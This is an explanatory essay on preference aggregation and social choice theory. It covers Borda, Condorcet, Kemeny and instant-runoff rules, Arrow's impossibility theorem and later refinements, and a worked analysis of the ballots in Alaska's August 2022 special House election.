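# Combining conflicting preferences into one ranking, and the information this discards

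## What it means to turn many rankings into one

Preference aggregation combines several rankings of the same things into one ranking or a single choice. Elections do this with ballots, the United Nations' Human Development Index with statistics on health, schooling and income, and leaderboards of language models with test results. A reward model, which gives each response of an AI system one number, does it with the judgements of people who compared the responses. Social choice theory, which studies these procedures, developed through the study of committees and electorates, and most of its vocabulary comes from voting.

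The choice of procedure matters mainly when people disagree, because two sensible procedures can then produce different rankings from the same ballots. Either ranking contains far less information than the opinions it combines.

### Options, rankings and profiles

A ranking lists options, such as candidates, countries, scientific theories, models or responses, from best to worst, so "A B C" means A first, B second and C last. It must cover every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Some versions of the theory allow ties, but the ballots in the examples below have none.

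A ranking shows the order in which a voter prefers the options, but not how strongly. A voter who slightly prefers A to B and a voter who dreads B can hand in identical ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book shaped the modern theory, accepted this limit on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, and so no use for information about the strength of preferences.

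A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. An aggregation rule turns every admissible profile into one collective ranking. The rule must cover all admissible profiles because people normally have to choose it before they know what the ballots will be.

Three options can be ranked in six ways without ties, so five voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 different profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a rule as anonymous if only the number of voters behind each ballot affects the result. Many rules are anonymous, but even for these there are 252 distinct cases. The collective ranking can take only six forms, or thirteen with ties. Any rule must therefore give many different electorates the same ranking, and choosing a rule partly means choosing which electorates to treat alike.

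Pairwise totals are a common summary of a profile. They give, for every pair of options, the share of voters who prefer the first to the second. Some rules require only these totals, but others depend on which option each voter ranked first, which the totals do not contain.

### Five rules

Plurality counts only first places. The option with the most first places wins, even if well over half of the voters rank it last.

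Instant-runoff voting also starts by counting first choices. If no option has more than half, it eliminates the option with the fewest, moves each of that option's ballots to the voter's next remaining choice, and repeats until one option has a majority.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and ranks the one that more voters prefer above the other. An option that beats every other option in these comparisons is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 for electing it. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. When there is a majority cycle like this, pairwise majority gives no ranking.

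The Borda score, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, awards points by position. With three options, each first place earns two points, each second place earns one and each last place earns none. An option's total also equals the number of times voters prefer it to a rival, added up over all rivals. The score is therefore equivalent to the option's average rank position and to its average share of support against the other options.

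Kemeny's rule, from the mathematician John Kemeny, picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences. In lecture notes on voting, the computer scientist Nisarg Shah describes the quantity to minimise as total unhappiness, which is the number of voters who wanted the opposite order for each pair, added up over all pairs. When pairwise majority produces a ranking without ties, Kemeny's rule produces the same one, so the two can differ only when there is a cycle or a tied pair.

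### Five voters, three options

Suppose that five voters rank three options as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A B C |
| 2 | B C A |

Three of the five prefer A to B, the same three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. Pairwise majority therefore gives the order A B C, with A as the Condorcet winner. Plurality gives the same order, with three first places for A, two for B and none for C. Instant-runoff voting elects A without eliminating anyone, because A already has a majority of first places.

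Kemeny's rule counts how many of the voters' fifteen pairwise preferences, three from each voter, a ranking contradicts. The ranking A B C contradicts four, because two voters prefer B to A and the same two prefer C to A. B A C contradicts five and B C A six. The three rankings that place C above B each contradict nine or more, because every voter prefers B to C. So A B C wins again, but only by one preference.

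The Borda score reverses the top two. A earns 3 × 2 = 6 points, B earns 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C earns 2 × 1 = 2, so the ranking is B, A, C. Ranking by average pairwise support gives the same order. A has 60% support against each rival, an average of 60%. B has 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C has 40% against A and 0% against B, an average of 20%.

Pairwise majority records only which option in each pair more voters prefer. A win by three votes to two counts as much as a win by five to nothing, so B's unanimous victory over C does not help B against A. The method also ignores the fact that two of the five voters put A last. The Borda score uses the size of every margin, so B's unanimous victory over C puts B ahead of A. The drawback is that A can be the first choice of a majority and still lose.

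The Borda score also makes the order of A and B depend on C. Without C on the ballot, A beats B by three votes to two under the Borda score as well. If C stays on the ballot but the two dissenting voters rank B A C instead of B C A, A has eight points to B's seven, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow later ruled out this kind of dependence in one of his conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny (2008), in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria decision aiding*, give an example in which two candidates with no hope of winning withdraw and the Borda winner changes. They think this is worse in decision analysis than in elections, because in decision analysis the list of options is largely the analyst's work.

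A defender of Borda can answer that C is relevant evidence, because two voters ranked C between B and A, which suggests that they see a wide gap between B and A. They may, but a ranking contains no distances, and those voters might consider all three options nearly equal. The Borda score treats each step down the ballot as worth the same to everyone, and nothing on the ballots supports or refutes that.

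Equal steps are also only one choice among many. Suppose a first place earns one point, a second place *s* points and a last place nothing. Plurality corresponds to *s* = 0 and Borda's scale to *s* = 1/2. In this profile, A has 3 points and B has 2 + 3*s*, so the winner depends on *s*, which no voter supplied, and B moves ahead once *s* exceeds one third.

Changing how many points each place earns cannot resolve every conflict between majorities and points. In a profile of 81 voters that Condorcet found, A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21. But B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that A can finish ahead of B on points only if a second place is worth more than a first.

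Because the result depends on C, voters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three voters who favour A rank C above B against their real opinion, the Borda points become six for A, five for B and four for C, and A wins. This weakness has long been known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Theorists usually start by assuming that ballots are sincere.

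The dispute between Condorcet's followers and Borda's is still open. In the five-voter case, choosing A gives three people their favourite and two people their last choice, while choosing B gives everyone their first or second choice. Which is better for the group depends on how much the three would lose if B were chosen and how much the two would lose if A were chosen, and the rankings record neither amount.

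### A winner, a ranking or a score

In the five-voter profile, Borda gives a different result from the other four rules, which all agree. A slightly larger group is enough to separate those four. *Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss, 2012) describes nine people choosing one drink for lunch. Four rank milk first, then wine, then beer. Three rank beer, wine, milk, and two rank wine, beer, milk. Plurality selects milk, which has four first places. Instant-runoff voting eliminates wine, which has only two, and then beer beats milk five to four. Pairwise majority selects wine, which beats beer six to three and milk five to four.

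The group needs only a winner if the kitchen has plenty of everything, but it needs a ranking if the kitchen may run out of its first choice. Turning a winner into a ranking takes an extra decision. With plurality, one could sort the drinks by first places, which gives milk, beer, wine. One could also remove the winner and vote again on the rest. The four milk drinkers then switch to wine, wine beats beer by six to three, and the ranking becomes milk, wine, beer. Both methods use the same ballots and pick the same winner, but they produce different runners-up.

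For instant-runoff voting, Brandt and colleagues suggest ranking the options in reverse order of elimination, so that the first one eliminated comes last. The table below uses that method, and for plurality it ranks options by their number of first places.

| Rule | Five voters | Nine people at lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A, B, C | milk, beer, wine |
| Instant-runoff voting | A, B, C | beer, milk, wine |
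| Pairwise majority | A, B, C | wine, beer, milk |
| Borda score | B, A, C | wine, then milk and beer tied |
| Kemeny's rule | A, B, C | wine, beer, milk |

Plurality and pairwise majority put the three drinks in exactly opposite orders. Instant-runoff voting ranks wine last, even though wine would beat either of the other drinks in a head-to-head vote. Many people ranked wine second but few ranked it first, so the method eliminates it before counting any second choices.

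Some rules give each option a score, and scores contain more information than a ranking. In the lunch example, wine gets eleven Borda points, and milk and beer get eight each. In the five-voter example, B gets seven, A gets six and C gets two, so A is close behind B and C is far behind both. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and taking the top of the ranking gives a winner. Each step discards information that can't be recovered from the result. For example, the ranking B A C could have come from these scores or from many others.

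The four-point gap between A and C comes from counting pairwise preferences, though it is easily misread as a measure of how much better A is. Two of the five voters prefer C to A. Borda points also depend on which options are on the list, so adding a fourth could widen or narrow the gap even if nobody changed their view of A or C. Scores based on measurements instead of rankings have other problems, chiefly whether units on different scales can be compared.

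### Who counts as a voter

The arithmetic is the same whether the voters are people or something else, such as criteria for comparing scientific theories, tests that order language models by their results, or annotators whose job is to compare responses. Bouyssou and colleagues observe that one can pass from elections to decisions with several criteria by replacing the word "voter" with "criterion", but they warn against doing so crudely. Equal treatment is a basic requirement for citizens but is inappropriate for criteria if some matter more than others. A person weighing criteria may also already know which of two options is better overall and can use that knowledge to adjust the procedure, whereas an electorate has no overall preference until a rule produces one. Brandt and colleagues make a similar point about merging results from several search engines, where fairness to the engines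 is not a goal in itself. A theorem proved for people remains true of anything that meets its conditions, but those conditions are usually justified by what people are owed or how freely their opinions can vary, and that justification may not apply to a criterion, a test or a pool of annotators.

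## Three voters in a cycle and Arrow's theorem

Three voters rank three options, and no two voters put any option in the same place.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C |
| 2 | B C A |
| 3 | C A B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by two to one. Any ranking that agrees with both results must place A above C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A by two to one. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

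Any ranking of the three options must therefore overrule at least one two-to-one majority. A B C overrules one, because it puts A above C against voters 2 and 3. B C A and C A B also overrule one, and the remaining three rankings overrule two. The ballots give no reason to prefer any of the best three, since each is the ranking of exactly one voter. Plurality and the Borda score both produce a three-way tie, because every option has one first place, one second place and one last place. Kemeny's rule also leaves the best three rankings tied.

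A committee that votes in rounds will get a winner, but which one depends on the order of the rounds. If the committee starts with A against B and then puts the winner against C, it ends with C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B, so whoever sets the agenda can pick the result. Arrow came to see avoiding this dependence on order as the main reason for wanting a collective ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended transitivity in the second edition of his book because it makes a group's choice independent of the path taken to it.

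Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. He and most later writers on voting studied the properties of particular procedures. Arrow instead listed properties that a procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them all.

### Five conditions

Arrow's framework has a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite number of voters, whose rankings may contain ties. In the conditions below, A and B stand for any two options.

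- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, complete and transitive, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A strictly above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter compares A and B the same way in one profile as in another, the collective order of A and B is the same for both profiles.
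- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair in every profile.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

Any four of Arrow's five conditions are compatible. Pairwise majority fails only social ordering, and the Borda score fails only independence. Copying voter 1's ballot fails only non-dictatorship, and always returning alphabetical order fails only unanimity. If the rule only has to handle a suitably limited set of profiles, pairwise majority meets the other four conditions.

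The word "dictator" suggests more power than the definition requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest, so he is always in the majority and counts as a dictator, although he only follows others. Unrestricted domain removes such coincidences because the rule must also handle profiles in which everybody else disagrees with the supposed dictator, and a voter who prevails even then can fairly be called one.

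### Why the conditions conflict

The usual proof considers groups of voters who can settle a comparison by agreeing on it. This version assumes that no ballot contains ties. A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all its members do, however the others vote. By unanimity, the group of all voters is decisive for every pair. The proof then shrinks this decisive group to a single voter.

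Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B when every member of a group prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. The group is then decisive for every pair. To show this for A over C, let the members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else rank B first and order A and C however they like. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption, and B above C because all voters prefer B to C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. Since this holds however the other voters order A and C, independence implies that the collective ranking puts A above C whenever every member of the group prefers A to C, so the group is decisive for A over C.

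The same reasoning works for C over B, except that the members now rank C A B and everyone else puts A last. Repeating the two steps from each new pair covers all six ordered pairs of A, B and C. With more than three options, it covers every other pair as well.

The next step uses the cycle. Take a decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, and suppose the voters have these rankings:

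| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | A B C |
| Second part of the group | B C A |
| Everyone else | C A B |

The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part of the group has prevailed against all other voters, since only that part wanted A above C. If it does not, A is level with C or below it, and therefore below B. Only the second part wanted B above A, so that part has prevailed against all other voters. Whichever part prevails has won with everyone else opposed, which makes it decisive for every pair.

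Starting from all the voters and splitting again and again, one eventually reaches a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Each step of the argument looks reasonable. In a cyclic profile, any ranking must follow some group's preference over everyone else's on at least one pair. Independence and transitivity then let that group decide every pair in every profile whenever its members agree, so the rule can't limit the group's power to the cyclic profile.

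A newer proof, in D'Antoni's *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (2024), makes the link with Condorcet more direct. Under independence, a rule is a set of tables, one for each pair of options, listing the collective result for every pattern of votes on that pair. With three voters and no ties there are eight patterns, and unanimity fixes the results for two of them. D'Antoni shows that all pairs must share one table, and that reversing everybody's vote must reverse the result. This leaves three free entries, and so only eight possible rules. Without independence and unanimity, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a ranking to each three-voter profile.

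Three of the eight rules are dictatorships. The others are majority rule, a "minority rule" that sides with the lone dissenter, and three rules that each contradict one particular voter except where all three voters agree. Each of these five produces a cycle on some profile. Condorcet's profile produces one under both majority and minority rule. A rule that contradicts voter 1 produces one when the ballots are C B A, B C A and C A B. Voter 1 prefers B to A and C to B, and in both cases another voter disagrees, so the rule puts A above B and B above C. But all three voters prefer C to A, so the rule also puts C above A, which completes the cycle. There are 128 candidate rules with four voters and 32,768 with five, so for larger electorates D'Antoni gives a general argument and a procedure for finding a profile on which a given rule fails.

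Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend this method to ballots with ties and strengthen the conclusion. They prove that for any rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions except social ordering, some profile produces a cycle through every option, so no option comes first or last. This is a stronger result because a cycle among only three options may be harmless if a fourth beats all of them.

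### The information that independence rules out

A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must rank the original cycle as a three-way tie. Independence then carries the tie over to profiles where it makes no sense. If A and B tie when two voters prefer A and one prefers B, then under equal treatment every two-to-one split must be a tie. Now let the ballots be B A C, A C B and A B C. A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, so the rule ties both pairs, and transitivity makes A tie with C even though all three voters prefer A to C.

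Independence forbids a rule from treating the two-to-one majorities in the two profiles differently, although a reasonable person would let them count in the second and cancel out in the first, where they form a cycle. When the rule compares A with B, it may use only the voters' opinions of A and B, and whether that pair belongs to a cycle also depends on their opinions of C.

Independence also rules out using the two options' positions on the ballot to rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four options, in which a first place earns four points and a last place earns one.

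| Voter | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A C D B |
| 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 3 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Borda points | A 10, B 11 | A 10, B 9 |

As in the five-voter example, the Borda score reverses A and B although no voter has changed their order of the two.

Some judgements of fairness also need information that independence excludes. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we need to know how each ranks the present division against one with the baskets swapped. Suppose society is comparing the present division with one in which some fruit is transferred from Bob to Ann. A rule that favours divisions without envy violates independence here, because it depends on how Ann and Bob rank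 the swapped division, which is not one of the two being compared.

Independence alone allows a rule to consider things other than preferences. For example, the rule could favour transfers from rich to poor and oppose transfers from poor to rich, even if the pattern of preferences were the same in both cases. But D'Antoni shows that, for ballots without ties, a rule that also respects unanimity and always produces a ranking must treat every pair of options the same way.

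Independence has had surprisingly little defence for a condition that excludes so much. Arrow gave the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close, where the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But in that example an option disappears while preferences stay fixed, whereas the condition compares two profiles over the same options. Arrow later argued that nobody can observe preferences about options that are not available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied with the example of the American presidential election of 2000. Independence excludes voters' opinions of both Abraham Lincoln and Ralph Nader from the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Opinions of Lincoln were irrelevant to that choice, but Nader was on the ballot, and opinions of him were as observable as any others.

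The economist Ian Little raised a more basic objection in 1952. He saw no reason why the collective ranking should bear any particular relation to the old one after people's tastes change. Arrow's defenders can answer that a rule adopted before anyone knows the ballots should behave coherently across the different sets of ballots people might cast. That supports having some condition of this kind, but it doesn't show that Arrow's is the right one.

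### Limiting the profiles

Pairwise majority works well if the troublesome profiles never arise. Three bears have to agree on the temperature of their porridge:

| Bear | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Papa | hot, warm, cold |
| Mama | cold, warm, hot |
| Baby | warm, hot, cold |

The options lie on a line from cold to hot. Each bear has a favourite point on the line and likes the porridge less the further it is from that point in either direction. Profiles like this are called single-peaked. Warm beats hot and cold by two to one each, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so the majority ranking is warm, hot, cold.

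Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always produces a ranking when the number of voters is odd and the profile is single-peaked. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are put in order. It beats any hotter porridge because the median voter and everyone with a colder favourite vote for it, and together they form a majority. Likewise, the median voter and everyone with a hotter favourite vote for it over any colder porridge.

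Condorcet's profile can't be single-peaked, whatever order the three options are placed in along a line. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, because at least one end is further from their favourite. In Condorcet's profile, each option is last on someone's ballot, so none can be in the middle.

Arrow accepted that some problems don't call for an unrestricted domain. If everyone cares only about their own consumption, a rule needs to handle only preferences of that kind. But single-peakedness depends on the voters, and no constitution can guarantee it. Candidates who differ on both taxes and immigration may not fit on one line. There is some evidence that discussion brings preferences closer to single-peaked, because it can lead people to see a question in terms of the same underlying issue even if they disagree about the answer. Cycles also appear to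 be fairly rare in real elections, but a committee still needs a way to decide when one occurs.

An even number of voters causes a smaller problem. If two voters rank C A B and B C A, their rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, although both voters prefer C to A. One remedy, due to the economist Hervé Moulin, adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. This makes the total odd, so Black's result applies again, but the designer of the rule must choose the phantom's ranking.

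Even when the method works, the collective ranking shows little about the conflict. The bears' ranking is identical to Baby's, and would be the same if Papa and Mama had agreed with Baby.

### Letting ties be intransitive

Social ordering requires ties to be transitive: if A is level with B and B with C, then A must be level with C. One could drop this and keep transitivity only for strict preferences. That is enough to stop the agenda-setter from controlling the result, and it blocks the proof at the shrinking step. When B is above C and A is merely level with C, it no longer follows that B is above A, so neither part of the decisive group has to prevail.

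The group can still shrink in other ways, though, and the outcome is unattractive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, proves a result dating from 1969 that every rule meeting the remaining conditions is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of voters get their way whenever they all agree, and the rule declares a tie between any pair they disagree about. Each member therefore has a veto, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

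A small oligarchy ignores most voters, but a large one seldom decides anything. If it includes all five voters from the earlier example, three who rank the options A B C and two who rank them B C A, they agree only that B is better than C. The rule therefore ranks B above C and ties A with both. Such a rule shows disagreement as ties, but it does so even when the majority is 99 to 1.

In the companion article *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) calls this kind of system "vastly unsatisfactory". He traces Arrow's result mainly to independence combined with "fixity", the requirement that a single collective preference relation settles every choice, whichever options are available. If fixity is a mistake, weakening transitivity was unlikely to help much, because a rule with intransitive ties still bases all its choices on one fixed relation.

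### Counting the options in between

The remaining approach keeps every profile and still requires a proper ranking, but lets the rule use more of the information on the ballots. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, proposes a modified independence condition. If no voter changes the order of A and B, or the number of options between them, from one profile to another, the collective order of A and B must stay the same. Arrow's condition requires this even when the number of options between them changes. In the four-option example, voter 1 had no options between A and B at first and two later, so the modified condition allows the Borda ranking of A and B to change.

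Maskin thinks Arrow's condition has one compelling purpose, which is to stop minor candidates from spoiling elections. He illustrates this with candidates from the Republican primaries of 2016:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Donald Trump wins under plurality, although 60% of these voters prefer John Kasich to him. If the middle group moved Marco Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win with 60% of the first-place votes. No voter ranks anyone between Kasich and Trump before or after the change, so the modified condition requires that the two stay in the same order. Plurality violates this condition, and instant-runoff voting also violates it when the shares are slightly different. The modified condition, though weaker, is enough to exclude this sort of spoiler.

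It also allows some evidence about how strongly people feel. Maskin shows that an onlooker with no information that distinguishes the options should expect a voter's preference between A and B to be stronger, on average, if C lies between them than if it doesn't. Without further assumptions, nothing else about strength follows from the ranking. For instance, we learn nothing about it from whether C ranks above both or below both.

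The main theorem concerns an electorate so large that no single voter affects the shares, with no ties on the ballots. Maskin assumes unrestricted domain, modified independence, and equal treatment of voters and of options. He adds three further requirements:

- Positive responsiveness: if A rises relative to B on some ballots, A does not fall relative to B in the result, and a tie between them breaks in A's favour.
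- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters each yield the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes top when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: as the shares of voters shift gradually, the order of two options cannot reverse without passing through a tie.

The Borda score is the only rule that meets all of these conditions.

Condorcet's cycle shows how conditions that don't involve points lead to Borda's scoring. Suppose every voter has one of the three cyclic rankings. Voters with A B C or C A B put A immediately above B, while those with B C A put B two places above A. If each ranking has a third of the voters, equal treatment requires A and B to tie, although two thirds of the voters prefer A. Modified independence then requires a tie whenever two thirds prefer A, however those voters divide between A B C and C A B. Positive responsiveness means that A finishes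 ahead only if its share exceeds two thirds, so A loses to B even if 60% of voters prefer A. The Borda score gives the same result because each preference for B is worth two steps and each preference for A only one.

Later work has clarified which assumptions are needed to single out Borda's rule. With three options, ranking consistency is needed. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy modified independence and several other standard conditions but differ greatly from Borda's. With four or more options, ranking consistency is not needed. For finite electorates, Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that unrestricted domain, modified independence and equal treatment leave only the Borda ranking, its reverse, and a rule that always declares everything tied. Unanimity eliminates the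 last two. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend Maskin's characterisation to finite electorates by replacing continuity with a requirement that small changes in preferences should not matter too much.

These results make Borda's rule look less arbitrary, but it still treats each step down a ballot as worth the same to everyone. Maskin points out that none of his conditions mentions comparisons between people, and that this comparison results from imposing the conditions together. The argument about strength also assumes an onlooker who can't tell the options apart. Maskin defends this assumption on the grounds that a society usually adopts its rule before it knows the options. But the people who later nominate candidates know the rule, and can add options that many voters rank between two rivals.

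*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence in a different way, to a condition called Coherent IIA. Together with five other conditions, most of them familiar from existing voting procedures, Coherent IIA singles out a method other than Borda's for deciding when one candidate defeats another. Anyone who gives up Arrow's condition therefore faces the old choice between points and majorities again.

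Voters may also misreport their preferences under any of these rules. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots. Suppose that at least three options can win and that voters may submit any ranking. Then either one voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or in some profile a voter does better by submitting a false ranking. Proofs of this Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem closely link such opportunities to violations of independence, which gives Arrow's condition a practical defence that he did not use himself. The theorem does not show how often voters could exploit the opportunity, or whether they would know enough about the other ballots to do so. Restricting voters to single-peaked preferences again avoids the problem, because nobody gains by lying when the rule chooses the median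 favourite. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended Borda's method centuries before Borda, and Ramon Llull both relied on solemn oaths to keep voters honest.

### Is there a popular will?

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that if democracy means government by the will of the people, Arrow's theorem shows it to be an illusion, because there is no coherent will for a government to carry out. Condorcet's three voters support Riker's argument. Each has a clear ranking, yet whatever the group chooses, two of the three prefer the same alternative to it. If they vote in rounds, the order in which the options come up determines the winner.

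The theorem supports only a weaker conclusion. It shows that every rule meeting the other conditions fails on some profile, but such a rule could still work on nearly all the profiles that occur. Arrow said later in life that most systems don't work badly all the time, and that he had proved only that all of them can work badly at times. When five voters all prefer B to C, the theorem gives no reason to doubt that the group prefers B to C.

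Riker's critics also reject Arrow's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that Arrow's theorem concerns the impossibility of trying to do too much with too little information. A voting rule must produce a complete ranking from every possible profile using only separate pairwise votes, without the positions, cycles and gaps that the ballots would reveal. On this view, the impossibility comes from restricting the information and doesn't count against democracy.

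This reply seems right about the theorem, but it does not fully vindicate Riker's opponents. Without the theorem's limit on the information a rule may use, many rules are acceptable, and the lunch example showed that they can rank the same three drinks in opposite orders. Someone who believes in a single popular will still has to explain which of these rules reveals it. It is probably better to claim only that some comparisons, such as unanimous ones, hold under any sensible rule, while others depend on the rule.

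For Condorcet's three voters, a fair rule can only declare a tie, even if it uses everything on the ballots, because each option is ranked first, second and third once and the three majorities are the same size. To separate A, B and C, the group would need information the rankings leave out, such as grades or comparable measures of how much each voter stands to gain or lose.

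## The Alaska House election of August 2022: one set of ballots, different rankings

Unlike Condorcet's three voters, most real electorates favour some option, but different voting rules can still produce different winners. This happened in Alaska on 16 August 2022, when voters elected a replacement for Don Young, the state's only member of the US House of Representatives, who had died in office. It was Alaska's first statewide election by instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Palin, a former governor, had run for vice president and was the more polarising of the two Republicans.

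Alaska published a record of how each ballot ranked the candidates. Graham-Squire and McCune compiled the counts below from that record in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022). Clelland independently arrived at the same numbers in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023). The table omits write-in candidates. If a ballot ranks only two candidates, the third counts as last.

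| First | Second | Third | Ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | Peltola | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | Palin | 15,467 |
| Begich | – | – | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | Peltola | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | Begich | 3,652 |
| Palin | – | – | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | Begich | 4,645 |
| Peltola | – | – | 23,747 |

There are 188,582 ballots, and 56,309 of them, about 30%, rank only one candidate.

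### Two rankings from four rules

Plurality needs only the first places. Peltola has 75,799, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810, so the ranking is Peltola, Palin, Begich.

Instant-runoff voting starts from the same totals. Nobody has a majority, so Begich, in last place, is eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 go to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, while the 11,290 that rank nobody else leave the count. Peltola then beats Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Ranking the candidates in reverse order of elimination again gives Peltola, Palin, Begich. Peltola's final total is 51.5% of the ballots still in the count but 48.4% of those cast.

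Under pairwise majority, a ballot that ranks only Palin counts for her against each rival and is not counted between the other two. Begich's total against Peltola is his 53,810 first-place votes plus the 34,049 Palin ballots that rank him second. The other totals come from the table in the same way.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich and Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 21,272 |
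| Begich and Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Peltola and Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich beats both rivals head to head, which makes him the Condorcet winner, and Peltola beats Palin. The pairwise ranking is therefore Begich, Peltola, Palin. There is no cycle, so Kemeny's rule gives the same order.

The Borda score gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place, but we also need a rule for candidates missing from a ballot. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, describe three options, which give each missing candidate nothing, half a point or a full point. If missing candidates receive nothing, Begich has 2 × 53,810 points from first places and 81,456 from second places, a total of 189,076.

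| Points for each unranked candidate | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189,076 | 170,717 | 149,644 |
| ½ | 211,585.5 | 186,998 | 167,162.5 |
| 1 | 234,095 | 203,279 | 184,681 |

All three versions rank Begich first, Peltola second and Palin third. Plurality and instant-runoff voting put Begich last, while pairwise majority and the Borda score put him first.

As in the five-voter example, the winner depends on *s*, the value of a second place when a first place is worth one point. If unranked candidates get nothing, Begich has 53,810 + 81,456*s* and Peltola 75,799 + 19,119*s*, so Begich leads once *s* exceeds about 0.353. Clelland finds nearly the same threshold for approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like. If every type of voter with a second choice is equally likely to approve it, Begich needs about 36% of them to do so, which would mean about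 1.25 votes per ballot. Voters averaged only 1.1 or 1.2 in six three-candidate races in St. Louis that used approval voting, so Clelland thinks Peltola would probably still have won.

### The second choices that did not count

Instant-runoff voting used only the second choices of Begich's supporters, because Palin and Peltola both reached the final round. The ballots of Palin's and Peltola's supporters contain 89,753 unused second choices, more than twice the 42,520 that the count used. Of these unused choices, 81,456 (91%) are for Begich.

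The official results also left out this information. They reported the first choices and the transfers from Begich, which are enough to show that Peltola beat Palin. As Clelland points out, they are not enough to show that Begich would have beaten Peltola, which required the full ballot record.

Begich's position was typical of what voting theorists call a centre squeeze. He was politically between Peltola and Palin, and only 8,297 ballots, 4.4% of the total, explicitly ranked him last. But he split Republican first choices with Palin and finished 5,163 votes behind her. That margin eliminated him before the count could compare him with Peltola.

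### More support for Peltola, fewer votes for Palin

Peltola would have lost the seat if 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin had come to prefer Peltola and ranked her first and Palin second. Peltola would have had 81,799 first places, Begich 53,810 and Palin 52,973, so Palin would have dropped out instead of Begich. Of the remaining ballots that ranked Palin first, 34,049 would have gone to Begich and 3,652 to Peltola, and Begich would have won by 87,859 to 85,451.

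Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that moving a winner up on some ballots never makes that winner lose. The extra votes help Peltola against either rival, but they also replace a final opponent she can beat with one she can't.

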